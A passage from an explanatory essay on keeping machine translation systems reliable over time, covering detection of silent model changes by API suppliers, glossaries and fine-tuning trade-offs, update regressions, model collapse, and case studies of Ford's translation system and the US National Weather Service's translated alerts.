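If nothing has changed, the dates are just labels, and shuffling them should make little difference. In an invented case with one token and three answers per date, the log probabilities are −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1 on the first date and −1.3, −1.4 and −1.5 on the second, so *S* is 0.4. There are 20 ways to split six answers into two groups of three. Only the real split and its mirror image give a difference of 0.4, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With three answers per date, even this clear separation isn't enough to conclude that the system has changed. With ten per date, there are 184,756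 possible splits, and the p-value can become very small.

In laboratory trials, the method often detected a single extra step of training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for a method that uses longer answers. The cheaper method needs log probabilities, which were reported by only 23% of the hosted models that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's text, and suggests that developers share samples to spread the cost.

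All these tests detect change rather than loss of quality, so a harmless software update or even an improvement can trigger the alarm. The operator can use the alarm to decide when to have people check translations. The shuffling procedure also works for inputs, for example to test whether the average share of unfamiliar words per text differs between two months.

### How often do hosted models change?

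Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 hosted models from 10 suppliers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They used a much higher threshold for flagging a change than in the laboratory, because so many tests would otherwise have produced too many false alarms. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year of observation. No supplier confirmed any of them. The researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they could not share details, though one of those two, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

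The risk seems to depend on the supplier. None of the 19 models from OpenAI had a suspected change. Of the 37 affected models, 34 have public parameters, and many companies host such models. An operator might expect such a model to be the same everywhere. At least one change was probably trivial, because the tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same.

A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a test that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses prompts on which two first tokens are tied, so that a model with its randomness turned down still alternates between them. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. The researchers checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. For one of these, the supplier's public changelog gives the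 cause. On January 29, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The supplier had announced the change, but an operator who didn't read the changelog could have kept requesting the old model by name and receiving answers from the new one.

Quality can also fall when the model stays the same. The Claude bugs of 2025 were faults in the servers and software around the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that three changes made Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code worse in spring 2026. The company reduced how much the model reasons by default, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction limited the length of its answers. Anthropic removed the length limit after four days, when broader tests showed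 a 3% drop in quality. The lower reasoning default lasted from March 4 to April 7.

As in 2025, users noticed before the tests did. Anthropic writes that its staff's use of the tool and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The company says that operators who used the models directly rather than through the tool were not affected. A translation app can go wrong in the same way, for example if its developers shorten the instructions they send with every text.

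### Why operators should log the exact version

Patterson and colleagues recommend recording the inputs, the outputs and the exact model version for every run, because a supplier can change the model while the operator's code and the texts that people send stay the same. Without a record of the version, an operator who finds more errors in October than in September can't tell whether the language or the model has changed.

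Suppose complaints about wrong product names start on October 3, and the log lists a new model version from October 1. The operator can send stored September texts to the new version and compare the results with the stored September translations. If the new version gets product names wrong that the old version translated correctly, the update is the likely cause. If it still translates the old texts correctly and makes mistakes only in texts about new products, missing vocabulary is more likely, and a glossary may be enough to fix the problem.

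The log should contain both the name the operator requested and the version the supplier reports, if any. In the Together AI case, the requested name alone would have shown no change. Even an exact version number would not have revealed the Claude bugs of 2025, so an operator also needs to run a few fixed prompts regularly and record everything else that affects the output, including the instructions, the glossary and the settings. According to Patterson and colleagues, small changes in the wording of instructions can shift a system's accuracy substantially.

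Stored outputs matter because the old model may no longer be available. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI kept dated versions of its models for only a few months. After that, an operator can't run the old version, and the saved translations are the only evidence of how good it was.

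## What does an update repair, and what does it break?

An operator who finds that a translation system fails on new product names can add them to a glossary without changing the model. If the problem is more widespread, someone has to train the model further or replace it. These changes can repair more kinds of fault, but they also alter how the system translates sentences it already translated correctly.

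### Adding terms to a glossary

Software searches each source text for glossary terms and adds the matching entries to the model's input. The model then has to fit the prescribed translations into grammatical sentences. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) explains that earlier systems forced the prescribed words into the output, which made translation slower and less fluent. Developers later trained models to follow the entries instead.

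An operator can add an entry to a term list in minutes and delete it just as quickly if it causes trouble. Translations of texts that contain none of the listed terms do not change.

WMT (2026) tested terminology use in two tracks. In one, systems received documents of about 2,000 words and a dictionary for the whole collection. In the other, they received only sample texts with translations and had to extract the terms from them. The organisers' findings paper, which Machine Translate lists in the conference programme, is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

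Systems that had the dictionary used it well. Liao and Melero reproduce the top of the official table for translation from English into Polish and from Spanish into Basque. The eight best of the 22 entries used the prescribed term in 93.4% to 95.7% of cases, compared with 96.4% for the human reference translations.

Software with a dictionary still has to find the entries that matter for a given passage. Liao and Melero split each document into chunks of about 500 words and supplied only the entries whose source term occurred in the chunk. If a term appeared in an inflected form that the software failed to match, the model did not receive its entry.

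An operator's job is harder than the WMT task because nobody supplies a list of this month's new terms. Old words with new senses are the hardest case. Somebody first has to notice that drivers now say "iced" for a blocked charging spot. If the glossary then says to translate "iced" as "blocked", the software will also match the word in "iced coffee", and a model that follows the glossary too strictly will translate the drink as "blocked coffee".

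A glossary entry makes a difference only when the model would otherwise have used a different term, as it usually would for a new one. Liao and Melero tested whether training on such cases helps. They trained the same model several times, each time with 76,000 glossary examples but a different share of "hard" ones, in which an earlier version of their system had failed to produce a prescribed term. A model trained without hard examples used 78.7% of the prescribed terms in a test from 2025, and one trained only on hard examples used 89.9%. The gain was largest for translation into Russian, at 15.7 percentage points, although the glossary examples contained no Russian. The models therefore seem to have learned to use the glossary rather than just memorise particular terms.

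Following a glossary can also make a text worse. The WMT data prescribes the same Polish translation for "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" becomes the Polish for "both the boot lid and the boot lid". COMETKiwi, a quality estimation metric, scored a version with a different second term 0.13 higher. An operator who uses such a metric to choose between translations may therefore select ones that depart from the glossary.

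The glossary itself may be poor. *Dynamic Terminology Integration for COVID-19 and other Emerging Domains* (2021) describes systems the company Tilde entered in an earlier WMT terminology task. Some entries in the supplied glossaries had wrong translations, and others mixed several terms, spelling variants or inflected forms. Adding the terms made no statistically significant difference to general translation quality, because the systems could already translate the test texts well. The paper concludes that a term collection has to be better than the translation system it is supposed to improve.

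Results also vary with the task. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, in which the German university FAU summarizes a competition on English and Turkish scientific texts, reports that models still fall well behind human experts at following expert terminology. But a fine-tuned model with only 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at correcting whole translations with a glossary.

### Retrieving current text during translation

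A glossary can supply a term, but not the sentences in which people normally use it. To supply those too, an operator can keep a store of current documents or approved past translations, search it for passages similar to each new text, and add the best matches to the request. If last week's bilingual press release mentions a new law, the model can copy the law's official name and the phrasing around it. This should work even with an old model, since the old models that Lazaridou and colleagues tested used a supplied article just as well as newer ones did.

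Search software also returns passages that don't fit, and models are not good at ignoring them. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) reports that noisy retrieved text significantly affected translations of idioms, even with Claude Sonnet 4, a strong commercial model at the time. Results were similar on 200 samples from each of three language pairs in WMT's 2023 terminology test.

Stored translations also become outdated. If an archive contains ten years of news articles with "Kiev", a search for similar sentences will keep returning them, and the model may copy the old spelling although it can produce the new one. The operator has to correct or delete old entries as well as add new ones.

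Glossaries and retrieval help only where somebody has written down the right answer or something close to it. If a system often leaves out clauses, or can barely translate from a language customers have started using, the operator has to replace the model or train it further.

### Fine-tuning and catastrophic forgetting

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a limited set of examples, often for one task. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model from Meta on a million Amharic sentences with English translations. Its score on COMET, a metric that compares translations with reference translations, rose from 45.6 to 71.5, a larger gain than any glossary could produce.

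The main risk is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when developers train a model further on new data. A model uses the same parameters for many abilities, and fine-tuning changes those parameters in whatever way reduces errors on the new examples. If none of those examples includes a request for a formal translation, nothing in the training prevents the model from losing the ability to produce one.

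Scholz and colleagues measured this with a larger Llama model, which had 8 billion parameters and already translated Spanish well. They fine-tuned it on a million examples of translation between Spanish and English. Then they tested its translation quality, its general abilities such as mathematics and coding, and how well it followed three kinds of instruction that matter for translation: to write formally or informally, to use masculine or feminine forms, and to make the translation longer or shorter. The table gives some of the results, and higher scores are better.

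| Model | Translation (COMET) | General abilities | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Fine-tuning that protects important parameters | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| General examples mixed in | 86.9 | 60.0 | 34.5 |
| General examples and 1,600 instruction examples mixed in | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same mix with differently worded instructions | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

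Ordinary fine-tuning raised the translation score by one point and cut the score for following instructions by more than half. When asked for a formal Spanish translation, the original model used the polite *usted*, and the fine-tuned one used the informal *contigo*. The translation score was based on ordinary requests, so it would not have revealed the loss on its own.

The third row of results uses *Elastic Weight Consolidation* (EWC), a method that makes it costly to change parameters on which old abilities depend. Let θᵢ be the current value of parameter *i* and θᵢ⁰ its value before the update. Training then minimises

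L(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

L is the error on the new examples. Fᵢ is an estimate, from a sample of other data, of how much the model's predictions depend on parameter i. The developers choose λ, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to learning the new task.

EWC kept general abilities within 1.7 points of the original model's, better than any other method in the experiment, but the model followed translation instructions hardly better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Scholz and colleagues suggest that general abilities depend largely on parameters that translation training barely changes, while formality and gender depend on the ones it keeps changing. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure how much individual parameters changed. Whatever the cause, an operator who checked only translation quality and general abilities would have approved the EWC update.

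The most effective protection was *replay*, which means mixing old kinds of examples into the new training data. Adding 1,600 examples of translation instructions to a million ordinary translations preserved most of the model's ability to follow such instructions. But those examples mostly used the same wording as the test, and the benefit almost disappeared when they were worded differently. Replaying one kind of instruction also didn't protect the others. A mix that included gender instructions raised the gender score from 17.8% after ordinary fine-tuning to 77.9%, but the formality score was slightly lower than without the mix.

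These results come from one family of models and a large amount of new data. A short update on a few thousand sentences would probably do less damage. Scholz and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, which other research has often found to cause less forgetting. They also did not test whether the models could still follow a glossary. If fine-tuning weakens that ability too, an operator who trains a model on new terms might no longer be able to add later ones through a glossary, which is the easiest way to add them.

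### Should developers continue training or start again?

Before any fine-tuning, a language model goes through *pretraining*, a long round of training on a vast collection of general text. Developers can continue the pretraining on newer text, or train a new model on the old and new text together. Training a new model avoids forgetting in the strict sense, because the model learns everything at once, but it repeats the training already done on the old text.

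*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple and the University of Washington, compared updating a model with training new ones from scratch, using 114 collections of English web text dated from May 2013 to July 2024. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first collection and then updated it on each later one in turn. They also trained seven models from scratch, with cutoff dates about two years apart, each on the text available by then. The updated model processed 440 billion tokens. The seven models together processed 1.16 trillion, which took 2.6 times as much computation.

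The table compares each approach with a model trained on text from the whole period. The numbers are differences in the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better, and 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher.

| Approach | Earlier text | Current text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on new text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Updates with half old text and ever smaller changes | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
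| Updates with an equal share for every collection so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| A new model about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

The model that trained only on new text was best on current text but forgot older text. Using old text for half of each update removed almost all of the forgetting. The model updated this way was also better on current text than the series of new models, mainly because the latest model in the series could be nearly two years old.

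The amount of replay matters. If training is split equally among all the collections, only 1% of the training in update 100 uses new text, which explains the poor result on current text. If half the training uses new text, each of the 99 older collections still gets about 0.5%. None of the four approaches stopped the models from ageing, and on text from later dates their perplexity was about 16% to 18% higher than that of the comparison model, which had already seen text from those dates.

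Replaying old text also hurt in fields that change quickly. Without replay, the updated model did as well as the comparison model on the current documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016. When half the training text was old and the changes to the model got steadily smaller, its perplexity was about 7% higher, partly because much of the replayed text is older than PyTorch. The same approach helped on questions and answers about mathematics. For a translator, replay should help preserve grammar and rare words, but it also keeps training the model on a ministry's old name, so no single proportion of old text is likely to suit every kind of text.

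Li and colleagues found no updating method that beat retraining on every evaluation. Averaged over 22 general tests, the best updated model in the main comparison scored 50.1, and the last of the retrained models scored 50.6. The study also relied on perplexity in English to measure time-dependent quality and used the same tokenizer throughout.

The Korean neologism studies showed that even a newly trained translation model isn't fully current. An operator who deletes the glossary when a new model arrives may therefore lose terms that the model has barely seen.

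### When a better model makes new mistakes

Suppose a company tests an old and a new translator on the same 10,000 sentences. The old one gets 600 wrong and the new one 500, so the error rate falls from 6% to 5%. Comparing the results sentence by sentence gives these invented numbers:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,200 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 300 |

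The update fixed 300 sentences and broke 200. Each of the 200 is a *regression*, an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. An update that fixed 100 sentences and broke none would have the same error rate, since only the difference matters:

change in errors = sentences broken − sentences fixed

The improvement in the example is real. If the new version were no better, fixes and regressions would be about equally common among the 500 sentences that changed, and a difference of 100 would be very unlikely. But two fifths of the new version's errors are in sentences the old version translated correctly.

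In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image classification, Yan and colleagues (2021) called such cases "negative flips" and measured the *negative flip rate*, their share of all test inputs. In the example, the rate is 200 / 10,000, or 2%. Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the measure to language tasks and found regressions throughout GLUE, a collection of tests for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

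Both papers reduced regressions with *distillation*, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to inputs the old model had handled correctly, to avoid copying its mistakes. Combining the answers of several models also helped, but it multiplies the computation for every request.

A regression can do more damage than an error that was there all along. Bansal and colleagues (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019) studied people who make decisions with advice from an AI system and learn from experience when to trust it. They showed that an update can make the system more accurate but the person and system together less accurate, because the new errors occur where the person has learned to trust the system.

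The invented update shows how this could happen in translation. Suppose all 600 of the old version's errors were in sentences with technical terms. The editor has learned this and corrects those sentences carefully but publishes the rest unread, so no errors reach the public. The new version makes 300 errors in the technical sentences, but its 200 regressions are in the ordinary ones. Unless somebody warns the editor, the company will publish those 200 errors, even though the new version makes fewer errors overall.

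Bansal and colleagues measured the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that stay correct. Here that is 9,200 / 9,400, or 97.9%. They also proposed penalising new errors during training, which can improve compatibility but make the system somewhat less accurate overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much people rely on the old version's strengths. A hospital whose experienced editors know the translator's usual errors has more reason to give up accuracy for compatibility than a free website whose users don't know them.

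Regressions remain a problem with language models. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied what happens when a developer replaces the general model underneath a specialised one and repeats the same specialised training. Some answers that had been right still became wrong, a change known as a negative flip. Their method adds a small trained component that pulls the new model back towards correct behaviour. It reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so more than half remained.

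Regressions are harder to count in translation than in classification because two versions can word a sentence differently and both be right. Reviewers can also change their minds, which looks like a regression. If they judged the new translations weeks after the old ones and rejected 3% of acceptable sentences that they had accepted before, 282 of the 9,400 would appear broken even if the update had changed nothing. It is safer to have the same people judge both versions side by side, as WMT's judges now do with competing systems.

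An operator can use the comparison to set separate limits for a release. A company that translates medical leaflets might accept a few more clumsy phrases but reject any update that mistranslates a dosage the old version got right. It could not apply such a rule with only the two error rates.

### When the new text comes from a machine

Developers train a translation model on new text to bring it up to date, but much of the translated text on the web is machine output, possibly including output from an earlier version of the same model.

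Machine-translated text becomes training data in a few steps. A company translates its website by machine and publishes the result with little correction. A web crawler copies the original and the translation. Other software matches the two versions and pairs their sentences, and the pairs go into the training data of the next system. Normally, nothing on the translated page indicates that a machine wrote it.

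In 2011, Venugopal and colleagues at Google proposed a *watermark*, a slight statistical preference among equally good translations, so that a company could recognise its own output on the web. This helps only with translations that carry the mark, and heavy editing can remove it.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson et al., 2024), which took 6.4 billion sentences that had at least one translation elsewhere on the web and grouped the versions of each. About 57% of the sentences belonged to groups in three or more languages. Translations in larger groups tended to be worse, which suggests that machines produced them, since few publishers pay people to translate a minor article into a dozen languages.

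The 57% figure is not the share of the web that machines wrote, because the collection left out sentences without a translation and the evidence of machine translation is indirect. It also describes text from before chatbots were in wide use, so it is a poor estimate of the present share. The most important finding for updates is that, in languages with little digital text, translations into many languages made up a large part of everything on the web, and many of them appeared to start from low-quality English pages.

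New words are especially vulnerable when machine translations end up in training data. If today's systems translate "doomscrolling" literally and thousands of websites publish the result, a future model's training data will contain many examples of the literal version and few of a better one. An update meant to repair the error will then reinforce it. Readers may eventually adopt the literal version, which would make it correct.

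### Does training on machine-made text ruin models?

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated this for many generations. Quality fell with each generation, a process they called *model collapse*. After nine generations, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a passage about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

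Model collapse begins with the loss of rare expressions. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 uses a certain idiom, and a model generates 5,000 sentences to train its successor. There is about a 60% chance that none of them contains the idiom, in which case the successor has no example to learn from. Each later generation can lose more expressions but cannot recover those already lost. Small errors in what each model learned also accumulate.

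In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that nobody has to throw away the original data. Shumailov's main experiment replaced each generation's text with the next. Gerstgrasser's team instead added the new text to everything collected before, including the human text, and did not see collapse in experiments with language models, molecule data and images.

A simple case shows why this works. Suppose a model has to learn just one number, such as the average length of a sentence, from a batch of examples. Its estimate is off by a random error with variance *v*. The next model learns from a batch that the first one generated. If each batch replaces the last, a new error of the same size adds to the old ones every time, and after *n* generations the variance is

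n × v

If the batches accumulate instead, the newest makes up only 1/n of the data and moves the estimate by 1/n of its error. The variance is then

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65 *v*, however many generations follow. After ten generations it is 10 *v* with replacement and 1.55 *v* with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of the same form for linear regression, a standard statistical model.

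The results of the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues also tested keeping 10% of the original data in each generation, and quality fell only slightly. Since then, researchers have argued mostly about which conditions are realistic. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues showed for a regression model that even 1% of machine-made data can stop results from improving as the data set grows. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), a reply to the general alarm, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature and argued that many predictions of collapse assume conditions that don't match how developers work.

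In 2026, translation developers deliberately train on machine-made text. Liao and Melero had Google's Gemma-4-31B write parallel texts around terms from medical glossaries and extract term pairs from existing translations. They discarded generated texts in which an annotated term was missing in either language, and pairs whose meanings seemed too far apart. They included the resulting 33,615 examples in the training data for the system that used the prescribed term in 94.2% of cases at WMT. This differs from Shumailov's experiment because glossaries and existing translations add information from outside the model, and the filters remove some of its errors.

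A total collapse of major translation systems therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep their older data and check what they add. The risk is greater for languages in which little older human text exists and much of the web is now machine-translated. Older data also can't help with newly coined words, because it contains no translations of them. How well an update handles those words depends on whether a person has published a good translation and whether developers can distinguish it from machine translations.

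## What does maintenance cost, and who does it?

People have to write the glossary entries, judge the translations and test each update, and few companies publish how much of this work they do. Ford Motor Company is an exception, because the specialists who ran its translation system described it in a series of papers up to 2015. The papers come from the people who built the system, which is older than today's neural models, but most of the upkeep they describe would be necessary with any kind of model.

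### Translating assembly instructions at Ford

Ford writes the instructions for building its cars mainly in English, but many of its plants are in countries where workers speak other languages. In the late 1990s the company began adapting software from Systran, a translation firm, to translate the instructions into German, Spanish, Dutch and Portuguese, as Rychtyckyj recounts in *Machine Translation for Manufacturing* (2007). The system had translated over 2 million instructions by 2004, more than 7 million by 2007, and over 23 million by 2012, when it covered seven languages.

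The vehicle instructions that Ford translated were long and kept changing. *Standard Language at Ford Motor Company* (Rychtyckyj, 2006) reports about 50,000 records, each a single sentence, for one vehicle in one language. Ford was then translating more than 25 combinations of vehicle and language, or at least 1.25 million records. An undated press article on the website of AppTek, which supplied Ford's Turkish translations, says the instructions for a vehicle may change three to four times in a model year, for example because Ford switches to different parts or tools. Software collected and translated the new records every night so that workers could read them the next morning.

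The system looked up each term first in a dictionary of Ford's own vocabulary, then in automotive, business and general dictionaries. *Applying Automated Language* (Rychtyckyj and Plesco, 2012) reports that a glossary for one language pair usually had at least 6,000 to 7,000 entries. Someone who knew both the language and the subject had to write the entries by hand. Many of the terms exist only at Ford, and some only in one department of one plant. For example, "shotgun" is an informal name for a piece of equipment, and a literal translation would mean nothing to a German assembly worker. Published glossaries from the Society of Automotive Engineers helped, but they were incomplete and went out of date.

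Ford's own entries went out of date too. New vehicles, features and manufacturing methods frequently changed the terminology, as Rychtyckyj explained in *Maintenance issues for machine translation systems* (2004), and users wanted to test and change translations and see the results in the system soon afterwards. If a long part name such as "side member bracket assembly medium" was missing from the glossary, the software translated it in pieces, usually wrongly. The work then fell to engineers at the plants instead of the translation team, and several of them might translate the same name without knowing of each other.

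After a significant change to a glossary, the team also retranslated the stored instructions. Otherwise, a worker could have read one name for a part in last year's instructions and another in this month's.

Changes to the software went through several groups before they reached a plant. Specialists in AI and linguistics tried out new rules on real company text in a closed-off laboratory. Production staff built the successful ones into the system and tested it for regressions. A separate group from the business side then tested everything on data that resembled everyday use. Approved changes usually went live during a short gap at a weekend, because plants around the world were using the system.

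### What the glossary work adds up to

Seven target languages with 6,000 entries each make 42,000 entries. Suppose that 5% of them need revision every year. The 5% is an assumption, not a figure from Ford. It gives

7 × 6,000 × 5% = 2,100 entries a year

With 7,000 entries per language, the result is 2,450. Assuming it takes 20 minutes to find out what a term means, agree on a translation and enter it, 2,100 entries take 700 hours, or about 100 hours per language. At that rate, no language needs a full-time editor. But the company needs seven people who each know a different language and understand car manufacturing, and it needs a few hours of their time every week. If one of them leaves, the company could easily fail to notice that a glossary no longer has an editor.

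Checking the output is probably the larger job. An evaluation found that the system translated 94% of the instructions into German correctly or acceptably. At that rate, about 3,000 of the 50,000 records for one vehicle would still be faulty, and finding them would take people much longer than retranslating all 50,000 would take a computer. Rychtyckyj and Plesco repeated the 94% figure in 2012 as the highest accuracy the system reached. This may well be the same measurement, since the 2006 paper had taken its figure from a 2002 publication, so it isn't evidence that a decade of upkeep kept the quality steady.

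By 2012, most errors came from what the team called "not found words", technical terms that were missing from the glossary. In 2006, Rychtyckyj had blamed most of the remaining errors in the assembly instructions on unclear English. Both statements can be true because they cover different texts. The team had already worked on the assembly glossaries for years by 2006, while the later paper covers text from across the company, including notes such as "CHK. FRT WHL FOR EXS VIB". Each department that started to use the system had its own terms that the glossary lacked.

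To decide which entries to write first, Ford used software that searched the source text for terms without a translation and sorted them by how often they occurred. The team could then estimate how many entries a department needed to reach a certain accuracy. Writing them all would rarely be worth the work, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 missing terms occur 10,000 times a month, with the 100 most frequent accounting for 6,000 of those occurrences and the 500 rarest occurring once each. Writing entries for the 100 most frequent terms would fix 60% of the occurrences, while the 500 rarest would take five times as much work and fix 5%.

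A ranking by frequency does not account for how much harm an error does, so the rare name of a brake part could rank below a common label on a menu. The list also leaves out familiar words with a special meaning, such as "shotgun".

### More users, but little useful feedback

In early 2010 Ford opened an internal translation website to all its employees. It handled about 2,500 requests a day by the end of that year and about 75,000 by the time of the 2012 paper. Most requests were a single sentence. These figures don't include the assembly instructions. In *Enterprise Application of MT*, Plesco and Rychtyckyj (2015) reported more than 200,000 requests a day across the company's translation service, which covered 19 languages and used over 90 specialised dictionaries.

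Computers can handle that kind of growth at fairly low cost. The number of dictionaries is a better sign of the workload, because each needs someone who knows when its terms change. Growth also brought more support requests, and the team had to search the company for glossaries and translations that other departments had made on their own.

Rychtyckyj and Plesco write that usable feedback was frustratingly hard to get. Many employees kept translating by hand instead of helping to improve the system. People often disagreed about what a good translation was, and the formal scoring methods were too complicated for casual users. In late 2010 the team emailed a survey to users named in the server's log, and 292 people replied. They tended to give the highest ratings to translations in the languages the team had spent the most time on. An exception was Brazil, where users were extremely happy with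 the Portuguese translations even though the team had done little to customise them.

Later surveys found higher satisfaction where people used the service more and sent more comments. Plesco and Rychtyckyj (2012), in *Machine Translation as a Global Enterprise Service at Ford*, took this as a sign that feedback is critical. It may be, but low satisfaction could also reduce both use and comments, because employees who find the translations useless are likely to stop using the service and so stop commenting on it.

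The same paper describes a better arrangement for departments that wanted automatic translation in their applications. Before giving a department access, the team examined sample texts, explained what the system could and couldn't do, and required the department to have people review the translations regularly. Key users could also override a translation within their own application, which made the people who could recognise an error partly responsible for repairing it. The team told some departments that they needed human translators instead.

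### Why these costs are easy to overlook

Programmers use the term *technical debt* for the future work that a quick solution creates. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that systems which learn from data build up a lot of this debt in places that programmers miss when they inspect code in the usual way. The learning program is often a small part of such a system, surrounded by software that collects data, prepares inputs and monitors results. The paper draws on engineering experience and doesn't measure what the debt costs, but three of the problems it describes are easy to recognise in machine translation.

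Maintenance is difficult partly because a model's inputs are *entangled*. The model combines them, so changing one can alter the effect of all the others. Sculley and colleagues summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose an operator improves the software that expands abbreviations, so that "FRT WHL" becomes "front wheel" before it reaches the translator. If the glossary contains only the abbreviation, its entry no longer matches, and the improvement causes a translation error. Ford had a related problem with spelling. Some engineers entered a term as "ABS" and others as "A.B.S.", which did little harm until every variant needed a translation.

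Another problem is *undeclared users*, people who build on a system's output without telling its operator. For example, a warranty department might count how often "brake noise" appears in translated complaints. If the translation team changes the preferred term to "brake squeal", the count drops to zero, and the department may conclude that the brakes have improved. Ford partly protected itself by requiring authorisation for each application that used the translation service, so the team knew which programs depended on it. However, the team deliberately let people use the website without registering, and only later discovered that the heavy traffic from South America came from a group in Brazil.

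Sculley and colleagues also warn about depending on data that somebody else changes. A translation system might take product names from a list that the marketing department maintains. If marketing changes the list, the translations change too, even though nobody has changed the system itself. The operator can work from a fixed copy and test each new version before using it, but the copy goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain two versions of the list.

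An operator who rents a model from a supplier avoids some of this work, such as preparing training data, but depends more on things other people control, including the contract.

### A service that stopped while its model still worked

The US National Weather Service issued no automated translations of its warnings for most of April 2025, and no published account cites poor translation quality as the reason.

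The agency had turned to AI because its bilingual forecasters needed up to an hour to translate one text, often on top of their normal duties. Stiefel and Manning reported in *Fine-tuning AI Language Translation Models for NWS Applications* (2024) that existing translation systems were not fast or accurate enough for urgent alerts. The agency therefore paid Lilt, a Californian company, to adapt models to the language of weather reports. Lilt's translations replaced the manual ones in late 2023, according to O'Malley's *National Weather Service no longer translating products* (2025).

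The contract expired on April 1, 2025, and the agency paused the service. Kemp (2025), in *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages*, reports that Spanish texts would also disappear from the agency's radio network. Anonymous employees of its parent agency, NOAA, told Kemp that restarting the service would be difficult if nobody signed a new contract within 30 days, because the agency would then have to invite new bids.

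The immediate cause was a new policy that required a department-level review of every NOAA contract worth more than $100,000, which delayed the renewal. MeriTalk's *NWS Scales Back AI Weather Translations Amid Funding, Planning Gaps* attributes this explanation to a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The translations resumed on April 28, according to Grist, nearly four weeks after they stopped.

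None of the quality checks described so far would have recorded this failure, because there were no translations to check, but the people who needed them were still worse off. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told Kemp about a Spanish-speaking family in Kentucky who misunderstood the English alerts before a tornado in 2021 and thought they should go to a higher floor. They learned from a Spanish alert that they should go to the lowest floor, and the storm then destroyed the second floor of their house.

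Other organisations also depended on the translations. An emergency official in King County, which includes Seattle, told Kemp that she had relied on them to meet a state law on alerts for people with limited English. When the translations stopped, she and her colleagues elsewhere had to start organising their own.

The new contract restored the five languages but cut the project's funding by 40%. It also barred the agency from starting on any new language before April 2026 and left it little ability to update or improve the existing models. Kemp's anonymous sources put the earlier spending at about a million dollars a year since 2022. If GAO's 40% refers to the same budget, about $600,000 a year remained. Neither amount is a good measure of upkeep costs, because the money also paid for research and building the models.

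The limit on updates could eventually do more damage than the pause. In March 2025, for example, the agency renamed its "Excessive Heat Warning" an "Extreme Heat Warning". Somebody has to make such a change in every language and keep the new name consistent. The public noticed the outage and complained, but a warning with an outdated name attracts much less attention, and it may take a bilingual forecaster to spot it.

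The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in January 2026 that 36 local National Weather Service offices and the National Hurricane Center offered AI translations. But the Weather Service had no long-term plan for the project because it was uncertain how translation would fit into its wider work, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). It also hadn't asked Congress for dedicated money in its budget requests for 2024 to 2026. For 2026, it was waiting for guidance on a presidential order, Smart Cities Dive reports. GAO recommended a plan that sets measurable goals and identifies the money, staff and computing needed for each. The agency agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

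The translations themselves seem good. *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (Yoksoulian, 2026) reports that translating a text used to take up to an hour and now takes 5 to 7 minutes in some cases, with accuracy scores above 95%. Those figures come from Trujillo-Falcón, who led a study of the program with a Weather Service scientist, so they are not an independent test. Even if they are accurate, a county official can't judge from them whether the service will still exist in two years.

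### When a supplier retires the model

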